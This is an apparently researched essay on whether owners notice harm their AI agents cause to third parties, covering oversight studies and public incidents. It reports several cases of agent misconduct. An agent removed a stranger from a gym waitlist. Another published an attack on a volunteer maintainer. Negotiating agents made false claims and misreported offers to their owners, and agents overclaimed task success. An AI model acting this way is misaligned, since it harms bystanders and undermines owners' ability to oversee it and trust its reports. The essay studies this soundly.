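# Do owners notice when their AI agents harm other people?

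## What is the problem, and why might an owner miss it?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as sending messages, booking rooms, buying goods or running code, without a person approving every step. Its owner is the person or company that sets its tasks and benefits from them. Other writers call the owner the user, operator or principal. A third party is anyone affected by the agent's action who neither owns the agent nor asked for the action. Sometimes pursuing what the owner wanted harms a third party without compensation, which economists call an externality. The question is whether owners notice the externalities their agents create and, if so, whether they do anything about them.

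Suppose a woman wants a particular coffee grinder and tells her agent to buy one as soon as any seller offers it for $180 or less. The agent finds thirty sellers, including a small shop whose website runs on a cheap hosting plan. It requests that shop's product page several times a second, all through Saturday. The shop's other visitors get error messages, and some of them buy elsewhere. The hosting company bills the shopkeeper for the extra traffic. On Sunday the agent's owner gets a notification that it bought the grinder from a large retailer for $164 and that it will arrive on Tuesday. She is pleased, and she sees no sign of the harm to the small shop.

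AI companies are already rolling out such agents to shoppers, and some retailers, including Amazon, are blocking them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). Angelo (2026), in *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*, reported that Cheq, a security company whose business includes verifying these agents, had recorded a hundredfold increase in their traffic. The clearest cases of damage involve a different kind of bot, the crawlers that AI companies use to collect data. According to the technology news site Slashdot, an OpenAI crawler knocked the website of Triplegangers, a seven-person company, offline during business hours, and the man in charge also expected a bigger hosting bill. Linares (2026), in *AI Chatbots Attacks May End the Internet as We Know It*, blamed AI companies' bots for part of a series of outages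 at the news site openDemocracy. Montti (2026), in *AI Bots Keep Overloading Servers. Should Website Owners Keep Paying?*, put the increase in automated traffic at 300% and said it brought sites no new revenue.

An agent can cause a stranger a loss without wronging them. Twenty-nine sellers failed to sell a grinder that weekend, and nobody owes them anything for it. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) treats competition this way. A firm that improves its AI system may cause its rivals large losses, and society has decided to allow that as long as the firm keeps to the law and consumers benefit. The paper argues for weighing externalities rather than eliminating them. The shop's lost sale is part of doing business, but somebody should have weighed the harm of crashing its website, and nobody did.

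### Unwanted harm and self-serving harm

The grinder story has two possible versions. In the first, the rapid requests were a fault. The owner would have been happy with hourly checks, and the extra requests gained her nothing and cost her $5 in usage fees. If someone showed her the action log, the step-by-step record of what the agent did, she would be embarrassed and change the setting.

Suppose instead that the $164 price lasted ninety seconds, and her agent beat the other buyers to it by sending every seller several requests a second. The harm to the shop is the same as before, but this time the agent has successfully done what she wanted.

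Korinek and Balwit draw the same line with a pair of examples. In both, a man named Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, and political polarisation rises. The examples differ only in how Mark responds. In the first, he is dismayed. They call this a failure of direct alignment, the match between a system and its operator's goals, because Mark gave the system too narrow a goal and it damaged something he cared about. In the second, he finds out and does not change course. The system is then directly aligned, but it fails at social alignment, the match with the goals of everyone it affects.

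An owner-aligned agent is one that reliably does what its owner wants, whatever weight it gives to other people. Making agents more owner-aligned should reduce unwanted harm, but by itself it does nothing to reduce self-serving harm.

Recent tests of agents mostly concern unwanted harm, which an owner who learned of it would presumably object to. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 AI models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and looked for actions the owner had never authorised, such as writing to the wrong person. It found violations in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 38.8% of the runs where the request was ambiguous. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which covers coding agents, uses the term "harmful success" for cases where the agent finishes the job but does damage on the way. Self-serving harm has had less attention. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that work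 on aligning AI has so far dealt with the company that provides the model and the person who uses it, and has left out third parties. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) calls for agents that fit society's norms as well as their users' intentions.

Some harms affect both the owner and a stranger. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent at a manufacturer. One vendor's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys, and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. The manufacturer overpays and the rival loses business. An accountant who tracks down the overpayment will also fix the rival's problem, without meaning to. The small shop in the grinder story might be helped in the same way in the first version,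 where the owner might wonder about the $5, but not in the second.

### Four steps from harm to correction

Detection means that the owner learns that a harm occurred and that the agent caused it. Correction means that the owner stops the behaviour, repairs the harm or prevents a repeat. To get from harm to correction, four things have to happen in order. A signal of the harm reaches the owner (probability s). She notices it (n). She traces it to the agent (a). She acts (c). If each probability is conditional on the steps before it, the chance of correction is the product:

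s × n × a × c

The first three factors alone give the chance of detection. The numbers below are invented. They illustrate how the chain behaves and estimate nothing.

| Step | Harm to the owner | Harm to strangers |
|---|---|---|
| A signal reaches the owner (s) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| She notices it (n) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| She traces it to the agent (a) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| She acts (c) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance of correction | 0.36 | 0.04 |

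The owner in this table is equally attentive in both columns, and when she knows that her agent has hurt a stranger, she does something about it more often than not. She still corrects harm to herself about ten times as often as harm to strangers.

Most of that gap comes from the first step. The owner is 4.5 times likelier to get a signal when the harm is to her, while tracing and acting contribute a factor of 1.5 each. If she always acted once she knew, the chance of correcting harm to strangers would rise from 0.04 to 0.06. If she instead heard about strangers' losses as reliably as her own, it would rise to 0.16. Other numbers would give a different result. If s were 0.8 and c only 0.1, more news would barely help, because the main problem would be her unwillingness to act. Evidence is needed to tell which factor is small, and therefore whether better warnings or better reasons to care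 would help more.

We expect s to be low for strangers mainly because the owner is not there when the harm happens. Faivre and Cen (2026) observe in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that the people who generate AI's social harms are usually not the people who experience them. In ordinary life, a neighbour can knock on the door to complain, but the shopkeeper does not know whom to contact. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same example in *Who Owns This Agent?*, where a misconfigured price-monitoring agent sends another company millions of queries an hour and slows its service for everyone else. The company sees the traffic but not the account behind it. The vendor that hosts the agent's AI model has the account on file but does not see what the agent did to the company. Neither can identify the owner alone, so the complaint never gets sent.

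Sometimes the victim does not know either. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, a survey of museums, libraries and similar collections, found that 39 of 43 respondents had seen a recent rise in traffic. Many had not realised that bots were the problem until the load took their collections offline. Most of them blamed training crawlers, not personal agents such as shopping agents, but a victim of a personal agent can miss the cause too, because a slow website looks the same whatever is slowing it.

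The owner does receive a message, "Grinder bought, $164", but it reports only success. *VeriHarm-Bench* warns that apparent success may reassure people so that the side effects go unnoticed. Few people open the action log of a job that went well. Permission prompts, which ask the owner to approve one action before the agent takes it, might not protect the shop either, because the harm comes from the total number of requests and each prompt would cover a single, harmless request for one web page.

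### What a check is worth to the owner

So far the owner has waited for news. She could also go looking: open the log, ask the agent how often it visited each site, or set a limit. That takes time, and whether she bothers depends on what she stands to gain. Treat her as someone who weighs expected dollars, and assume that once she detects a harm she corrects it in full. She checks if

cost of checking < Δd × (h + (α + ρ)H)

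Here Δd is how much the check raises the chance of detection, h is the harm to the owner, and H is the harm to others. α is the weight she gives to others. At 0 she does not care about them, and at 1 she values a stranger's dollar as much as her own. Korinek and Balwit describe the same range, from caring about others much less than oneself to what they call perfect altruism. ρ is the share of H that she bears through complaints or liability.

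The numbers in this example are also invented. A check takes $2 worth of her time and raises the chance of detecting the fault by 0.1. The fault costs her $5 and the shop $100. She gives strangers' losses a weight of 0.05, and 0.02 of the harm comes back to her. Her expected gain from checking is 0.1 × (5 + (0.05 + 0.02) × 100) = $1.20, which is less than $2, so she does not check. With the shop's loss counted in full, the expected gain is 0.1 × (5 + 100) = $10.50, over five times the cost of the check. Any check that costs between $1.20 and $10.50 is worth making overall, but not worth it to her.

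Any one of three plausible changes would reverse this result. She would check if α and ρ added up to a little over 0.15 instead of 0.07, if the check cost only a dollar, or if her own loss were $14 instead of $5. But the formula also assumes that she knows H. An owner who has never thought about the shop's server has even less reason to check, because she in effect sets H to zero, which makes the check worth 50 cents to her.

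In the self-serving version, h is negative. Suppose the rapid requests save her $16. The weight and the comeback on the shop's $100 loss come to $7, so she is $9 better off leaving the agent as it is. A check is then worth nothing to her, because she would not act on the result. Yet stopping the requests would leave her and the shop together $84 better off. Some people in this position may prefer not to find out, which psychologists and economists call wilful ignorance.

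The law is the traditional way to raise ρ. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that shaping an agent's behaviour will often mean giving its human principal an incentive. But Darapaneni and colleagues point out that an externality can be internalised, or made to fall on whoever caused it, only if someone can trace it to an actor. So when the shopkeeper can't identify the owner, the owner is less likely to hear about the harm (low s) or to have to pay for it (low ρ).

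Darapaneni and colleagues model what share of an agent's actions an organisation should review when errors can spread through unreviewed actions. The answer depends on the cost of one review and the expected harm from one unreviewed action. If that harm is 0.8 times the cost of a review, and errors spread at the rate they choose for illustration, the cheapest policy is to review about 92% of actions. But if the owner bears only 30% of that harm and counts only her share, the same formula makes reviewing nothing her cheapest policy. They acknowledge that nobody has estimated the model's parameters.

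In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms whose AI agents divert computing capacity from their owners' work to tasks of their own. The more capacity agents divert across all firms, the more likely it is that every firm suffers a loss. Each owner takes that likelihood as given and so ignores her own contribution to it. In the model, a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can leave people better off, but verifying more without reducing capacity does not necessarily do so. When every firm verifies more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and part of the benefit disappears.

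### What could make the prediction wrong

The pessimistic prediction is that owners will correct harm to themselves and mostly miss harm to strangers. It could fail in several ways.

People might care more about others than α = 0.05 implies. Many shoppers would feel bad if they learned that their bargain hunt had ruined a shopkeeper's Saturday, and they would fix it. Conscience can also lead someone to set a polite limit before anything goes wrong. But owners can't respond to a harm they don't know about.

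Reputation and retaliation may help some owners notice harm. A company that sends out agents under its own name risks its reputation if they behave badly. If a shop retaliates by blocking the grinder-hunter's agent, the harm now affects her too, because she can no longer buy there, and the block gives her some sign that her agent caused a problem. But blocks can be crude. A retailer that blocks all shopping agents punishes considerate and careless owners alike, and owners can't tell from the block which they were.

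Complaints might get easier to send. If agents carried a contact address the shopkeeper could write one email, and one email might be enough.

The most serious challenge is that the agent itself might tell the owner, unprompted, that it had requested one shop's page 200,000 times, that the site had begun to fail, and that it could slow down if she liked. The signal would then reach her, and she would hardly need to trace it. If s and a are set to 0.9 in the strangers' column and the other values stay the same, the chance of correction rises from 0.04 to 0.24. Checking would take her only the few seconds needed to read a sentence.

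An owner can learn about harm from an agent only if the agent knows about it and reports it accurately. An agent using a website can see errors and slow pages, but not the customers who gave up. Agents also misreport their own work. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) ran 16 models on everyday digital tasks and flagged runs in which the agent overclaimed, meaning that it reported success on an unfinished task or claimed an action it had never taken. They flagged 27.4% of runs in a clean setting and 61.4% after adding everyday hazards, such as a message from an acquaintance contradicting the owner, or an error that left it unclear whether a payment had gone through. They measured claims about the task, not damage to bystanders, so these figures are not rates of hidden harm, but they show that the agents' accounts were often wrong in these tests.

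### Why look at routers, stoves and cars?

Agents are new, but people have long owned things that hurt others. A hijacked router can help attack strangers' websites while its owner streams a film without interruption. A wood stove warms one house and sends its smoke into the next. A car's exhaust mostly reaches people outside the car. In each case, the owner controls the thing and benefits from it, other people bear some of the harm, and correction has to pass through the same four steps. These cases also let us test the later steps separately, which is hard to do with thought experiments. If someone writes to tell an owner that her device is attacking people, s is close to 1, so any failure to act must come from those steps.

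The cases involve different kinds of harm. The router's owner gains nothing from the attack and would stop it if that were easy, so her behaviour is evidence about unwanted harm. The stove's owner wants the heat and the driver wants the journey, so their cases are closer to that of the woman whose agent got the ninety-second price.

The comparison is weakest where agents can do things the older technologies cannot. Unlike a router, an agent can explain itself in plain language, and its owner can often correct it with a sentence, where a router's owner might have to reinstall software. If owners of hijacked devices fail mostly because they cannot tell what is wrong or how to fix it, owners of agents may do a good deal better. But an agent can cause many kinds of harm to people who have no idea whose agent it was, while a stove does one kind of damage in one place, under a chimney the neighbours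 can see. People also get agents so that they do not have to watch the work, whereas somebody has to tend a stove.

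## Do people who supervise AI agents catch what goes wrong?

### Approving one action at a time

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs commands on its owner's computer. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people answer those prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment created only for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

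Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused to approve the command. An automated check that reviews each action before it runs blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that the check allowed, and 110 were allowed by both the testers and the check.

Fatigue seems to be one reason testers missed dangerous commands. They blocked about 17% of those that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who had already got through 50 prompts may include more who were clicking fast from the start.

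Figures from real use are harder to interpret. Owners using Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, but careful owners would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were safe. The 3% they refuse is close to the rate in the experiment, where testers late in a session refused about 5% of plainly dangerous commands. Most of the Claude Code prompts are presumably harmless, so the similar rates suggest that by then the testers could barely tell a dangerous command from a routine one, or had stopped trying. The comparison is loose because the two groups are different people doing different work.

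The same owners reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, which suggests that people do read some requests for approval. The figure doesn't measure how often they catch danger, because an owner may reject a safe plan when she wants the job done differently. A plan comes once, at the start, and concerns what the owner wants. Reviewing it might also be a better time to protect strangers. A plan for buying the coffee grinder could have included the fact that the agent would check thirty shops several times a second, and the owner might have wondered about that.

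Many owners have limited permission prompts or turned them off. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets certain commands run without asking. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with prompts off.

The company published these findings to support its decision to make the automated check the default in place of manual approval, partly so that owners could leave its agents running for hours. A study of hired testers in a dummy project helps its case, because such testers are probably less vigilant than owners guarding their own work. The company also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action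 that the owner had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Nobody assigned owners to a mode at random, so some of that gap may reflect who chose each mode and for what work. But serious mistakes still got past these owners, even though their own projects were at risk.

### Checking the finished work

People may do better when they can review finished work at their own pace. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made a mistake that caused the supplied tests to fail in another two, and introduced a silent defect, meaning a mistake the tests did not detect, in the last two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions, so a pass did not prove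 that the code was right.

One task was to total each member's charges at a business that runs classes. The defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they left in place (79%), they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though one group had only six people and the other seven. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

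Dissanayake and colleagues also worked out where each attempt had failed:

| Stage reached | Defects (of 71) | Share of those at the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 | 92% |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 62% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

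Participants fixed two more defects without going through these stages.

These numbers fit the chain s × n × a × c quite well. Evidence of the defect reached participants in 35 of 71 cases (s ≈ 0.49). When it did, they recognised the defect 86% of the time (n). Tracing it to the agent was trivial because the agent had written the code (a ≈ 1), and participants fixed the defects they recognised 87% of the time (c). In most of the failures, no evidence of the defect reached the participant. Nearly everyone checked something, but many only reran an old example or asked the agent to look again.

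This gives some reason to think warnings would help, since people who saw the evidence mostly dealt with it. But these participants could produce the evidence themselves by typing the right test into a window, and the grinder's owner has no such test for harm to the small shop.

Checking well also took time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra five minutes went on the repair, but much of it was presumably spent checking. Owners seem to consider whether checking is worth the time. In interviews with 12 regular AI users before the experiment, people said they checked carefully when a task mattered to them and let things through when it did not or when they were in a hurry. One participant in the experiment said they had put in less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes".

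Some of the 12 interviewees thought that seeing an AI system fail made people more careful. One recalled starting to check things after an AI system cited an article that did not exist. In the experiment, this effect seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, participants caught about the same share of silent defects after seeing a visible failure (40%) as before (39%).

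Showing participants their actual results may have worked better. Halfway through, they saw how their first three solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. Practice with the tasks could explain part of the rise. An owner could perhaps get a similar report on her agent's past mistakes, but it would include harm to strangers only if those strangers had found a way to complain.

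### Reading the log

Owners can check an agent's action log as well as its final result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people do this with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps as it goes. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used the agent for three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts at it ended in a wrong answer. Participants complained that the log was long and repetitive. One participant, who was ordering a pizza, read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but only two were there.

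The researchers tried several shorter displays and combined the best ideas into a new one, which listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. In a final study, again with 12 people, participants found errors faster with the new display. Their accuracy improved by only about 0.2 standard deviations, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new display that the agent was right, by about 0.85 standard deviations. These estimates are rough because the study was so small. Participants often said they accepted wrong answers because the agent had gone about the task in a reasonable way. The log of the grinder purchase would also look reasonable, since the agent compared thirty sellers and bought from the cheapest.

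Professional developers also take shortcuts when they supervise agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. One of their rules of thumb was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, which misses any defect the tests don't detect.

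The developers also set limits before the agent started, a step that the laboratory studies mostly leave out. Such limits could matter a good deal for strangers, because they do not depend on the owner hearing about a harm. For example, a cap of one request an hour protects a small shop even if the agent's owner never thinks about the cap again, although she does have to think of setting it beforehand.

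### Bargaining through agents

In the studies so far, a careful enough person could have found the fault. Owners may be less able to do so when their agents deal with other people's agents and the owners see only the outcome.

In December 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long market in which AI agents traded for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude, its AI model, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agent should bargain. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then wrote the listings, haggled and closed the deals without consulting their owners. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and that the employees then met to hand over the goods. One employee found that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

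Anyone would notice that mistake, but the company was also testing for a subtler one. It ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each owner had a 50% chance of instead getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, and nobody knew that the models differed. The 186 deals came from one of the all-Opus runs, the only run that counted, so nobody really lost money to a stronger agent.

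In runs that mixed Opus and Haiku agents, owners with Opus did better on paper. They completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus was selling it and $35 when Haiku was. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 in one run and $38 in another.

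The employees then ranked their results from all four runs, still unaware of which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 preferred the Haiku run. Tossing coins would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The employees also rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

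With only 28 people to compare, the ranking could easily have missed a modest tendency to notice. Still, these owners were better placed to notice than most people will ever be, because they could see the alternative results, knew the goods, and bore the losses themselves.

Anthropic's write-up does not show whether owners with stronger agents noticed that the other side had done badly, because it gives no separate ratings from owners whose Opus agents sold to Haiku agents. Those sales averaged $24.18, against $18.63 when both sides had Opus. The overall fairness ratings offer only a weak hint that owners did not notice. If the scale ran from "unfair to me" to "unfair to them", sellers who felt they had done too well would have pushed the Opus average above the middle, but it stayed close to the middle. However, Anthropic describes the scale only as running from unfair to one party to unfair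 to the other. If the parties were the seller and the buyer, an owner's ratings of her lucrative sales and her cheap purchases would cancel out in the average.

Getting a good price does not necessarily wrong the other side, but some of these owners had said they did not want to bargain hard. One asked his agent to be nice and "not a haggler", because the people on the other side were his co-workers. Telling an agent to be aggressive did not significantly change what it paid, or what it sold for once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. If bargaining style matters so little and the model matters so much, a considerate owner whose strong agent bargains politely could still gain at a colleague's expense without finding out.

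*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that an owner's involvement does not keep an AI agent in line and may even make it behave worse. The study ran 11,200 negotiations between AI agents, across seven bargaining games and eight models. In some of them, one agent had an owner whom it could consult privately and who had to approve the final deal. Another AI model played the owner, so the results are about how agents behave, not how well people pay attention.

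The side with an owner present did 13.7% better on average, but its agent also behaved worse towards the other side. It made false claims, invented urgency or brought in terms that were not up for negotiation in 5.5% of runs, up from 2.6%. Most of the increase came from inaccurate statements about where the negotiation stood, which may have been confusion more than deceit. This behaviour did not bring in more money. The agents also misled their own owners in 14.3% of runs, for example by reporting an offer of $52 when the real one was $48. The owners could not see the agents' conversation, so everything they knew about the other side came from their own agent.

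In another version, the owner answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". The extra money disappeared, but misbehaviour towards the other side, at 3.7%, was still higher than with no owner. So an owner who approves whatever she sees might leave the other side slightly worse off than if she had stayed away.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The agent had to ask the simulated owner for her preferences when she was present, but had them in its instructions when she was absent, so her presence was not the only difference between the two conditions. Pan and colleagues calculate that longer conversations explain about a third of the rise in misbehaviour towards the other side. The rate of such misbehaviour fell in one of the eight models. A real owner might also ask sharper questions than a simulated one, although the 97% approval rate for permission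 prompts gives some reason to doubt it.

### When someone else bears the harm

None of these studies varied who would bear the harm. For example, none compared how often people caught the same fault when it was presented as damage to their own work and when it was presented as damage to a stranger's. We can therefore only infer what the results mean for third parties.

These results suggest an upper bound on how often owners notice harm to other people, because most of the faults would have hurt the owner. Her code would break, or she would get the wrong answer about the aquarium. The scale that Anthropic used to grade harm in real sessions also leans toward harm to the owner, since its examples of serious harm are rows deleted from a production database and the leak of a company's source code. If people miss most of the faults that would hurt them, they should miss even more of the harm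 that happens to somebody else out of their sight.

This applies less well to the 1,053 testers than it seems to, because they were not working on their own code. The harm to the owner, h in the formula for when a check is worth making, was therefore close to zero for them. Someone who stood to lose a month's work might read the prompts more closely, so 13.6% may underestimate how well owners protect themselves.

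Like an owner whose agent harms strangers, the testers had nothing of their own to lose, but in their case the harm to others, H, was also close to zero. They had every reason to think that a dummy project contained nothing anybody would miss. An owner who believed that a real shop was about to go offline might take more care. The 13.6% is best read as a measure of how people handle prompts when little depends on the answer. That may describe a lot of real use, since owners who never think of strangers act as if H were zero.

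The figures from real projects make a stronger case for an upper bound. Those owners had something to lose, and many had still turned the prompts off. They would have less reason to look for a stranger's loss, and the danger would seldom be spelled out for them as it was for the testers. If only one such harm in five showed up where the owner could see it, and she caught those at the testers' rate of 13.6%, she would catch less than 3% of all such harms.

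*Looks Fine to Me* happens to allow a rough comparison between defects that would directly hurt other people and defects that wouldn't. In three of its six tasks, the silent defect would have hurt the business's members more or less directly, by ignoring their refunds, leaving them off class lists or losing their place on a waiting list. Participants fixed 17 of 35 of those defects, against 11 of 36 in the other three tasks. The pessimistic prediction implies the reverse. The difference probably has little to do with whom the defects would have hurt, because the tasks varied so much in difficulty. Participants fixed the refund defect 9 times out of 12, but only once in 12 did they fix a defect that merged back-to-back classes, which came from a single "less than or equal to" sign that should have been "less than". The comparison is also limited because the members were fictional and participants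 needed working code in every task. The results do at least show that the visibility of a fault can easily outweigh any effect of who suffers from it.

Some evidence suggests that people want more control when their agent deals with somebody else. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. Writing and sending an email to a professor produced the sharpest drop in trust, to 3.10 out of 5, and the strongest wish for the agent to ask first, at 4.65. Checking that an assignment was ready to submit had higher stakes but not the same effect. Some students were unhappy that the agent had acted without first showing them what it would do, even when they thought the result was fine.

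Pochampally and colleagues attribute this to the email being irreversible and visible to an outsider. That could help third parties whom an agent contacts directly, but it would help the shopkeeper less, because loading a web page does not feel like contacting anyone. It also does not show that the students were worried about the professor. A clumsy email would have embarrassed the student who sent it, so most of the harm in this case would have fallen on the owner. People who want to see a prompt also may not read it.

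Supervising an agent may even draw owners' attention away from harm to other people. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) watched people supervise agents on web pages with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes or misleading options. The agents often failed to recognise the tricks, and when they did, they still tended to put finishing the task first. Having a person who could step in helped avoid more of the tricks, but supervising tired people and narrowed their attention. These tricks threatened the owner's own money or privacy and were on the page she was watching. If owners' attention narrows to the task, they seem even more likely to miss harm to someone who has no part in it, although Tang and colleagues did not test that.

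The 1,053-tester design could easily be adapted into a direct test. Each tester would get a small project that earns her a bonus if it survives the session. For half the testers, chosen at random, the dangerous command would wipe out their own project. For the rest, it would wipe out another tester's project, and that tester would lose the same bonus. The prompt would state the consequence equally clearly in both cases, so any difference in refusals would have to come from how much people attend to, or care about, a stranger's loss. Finding no difference would seriously weaken the idea that owners neglect strangers because they do not care, and the case for pessimism would then depend on owners never getting the signal.

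## Who noticed when agents harmed strangers?

A few cases in which agents harmed strangers have become public. They offer some evidence on who notices first, how the owner finds out, how long that takes and whether anyone repairs the damage.

### A stranger's place on a waiting list

In April 2026, Andrew, a Melbourne man who works for a company that sells AI products, asked OpenClaw to book his gym classes. He already used the agent for his email, calendar and restaurant bookings. Tidy (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class*, reported that the agent bypassed the gym's rules and booked him into classes months ahead.

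Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class, and he asked the agent whether it could move him up. It replied that it had cancelled the first person's place on the list to test what the booking system would allow, and that he was now third. He told it to undo the change. It said that it could not, and that the person would have to rejoin at the end of the list.

Andrew found out that his agent had removed a stranger from the waiting list because the agent told him. News accounts disagree about whether the removal came before or after he asked about the list. Tidy and the Australian technology magazine Information Age put it after, while The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* puts it before. None of the accounts suggests that he asked the agent to remove anyone, and Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), said he had not explicitly approved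 the removal. Still, people normally move up a waiting list only when somebody ahead of them leaves, so it is hard to see how the agent could properly have helped him.

Andrew responded to the message, apparently the same evening, by having the agent draft an email warning the software provider about the flaw. He approved it with "Yeah, send it". The warning may have protected other members, but it didn't help the person who had lost the place, and according to The Next Web, nobody appears to have contacted that person. The gym's staff could presumably have restored the place by hand, because the agent had given Andrew the person's user ID.

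This case counts against the pessimistic prediction, because the agent volunteered the news. But the agent had moved Andrew up by removing the stranger, so the harm was part of the good news. Crashing the small shop's website didn't make a coffee grinder cheaper, so an agent could describe that purchase honestly without mentioning the shop. Perhaps agents will often report harm that was a means to the owner's goal and seldom report harmful side effects. One case can't establish that, but researchers could test it by building both kinds of harm into the same tasks and counting how often agents report each.

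Andrew is the main source for the story, and Information Age noted that his job had made many people sceptical. He has since deleted his blog post about the episode and declined to talk to the BBC. The software provider would not discuss it with the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, which broke the story. The messages quoted in the press fit his account, but they presumably came from him too.

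### An attack on a volunteer

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh rejected a proposed change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library he helps maintain as a volunteer. The change came from MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent. The agent researched him, wrote a 1,100-word attack on him for refusing its code, published it on its own blog and linked to it in the discussion of the rejected change. Shambaugh described the incident in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

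Shambaugh noticed the post quickly and spent hours that same day drafting a public reply. He had experimented with AI agents and had already identified MJ Rathbun as one, so he did not mistake the post for the work of an obsessive human who might come after him. He pointed out that most people would be less prepared.

He could not work out whose agent it was, so he asked anyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether it was theirs. The request would have been pointless if owners always knew what their agents were doing.

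The owner came forward anonymously about six days after the attack, and Shambaugh later published the owner's explanation on The Shamblog. The owner had set the agent up as "a kind of social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and had let it manage its own schedule. Most of their messages to it were five to ten words long. When it told them someone had commented on its work, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They had told it to blog frequently so that they could read about its work there instead of getting messages.

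The attack therefore appeared in the place the owner had chosen for monitoring the agent. The owner said they had not read it before it went up. The agent later told the owner about the negative reactions, and the owner said they replied only "you should act more professional".

In this case complaints reached the owner even though nobody knew the owner's name, because people could reply to the agent and the agent told its owner. The complaints led to very little correction. The agent posted an apology but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects on GitHub. It ran for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the owner to shut it down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

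Shambaugh suspects that the owner was too curious about the experiment to stop it. If so, the problem was willingness to act (c), and a stronger warning might not have helped much. It is also possible that the owner never grasped how bad the post was. They recalled hearing about "negative feedback" on the proposed change, which sounds like an ordinary quarrel between programmers. An agent's accurate summary can still omit the detail that would have made its owner act.

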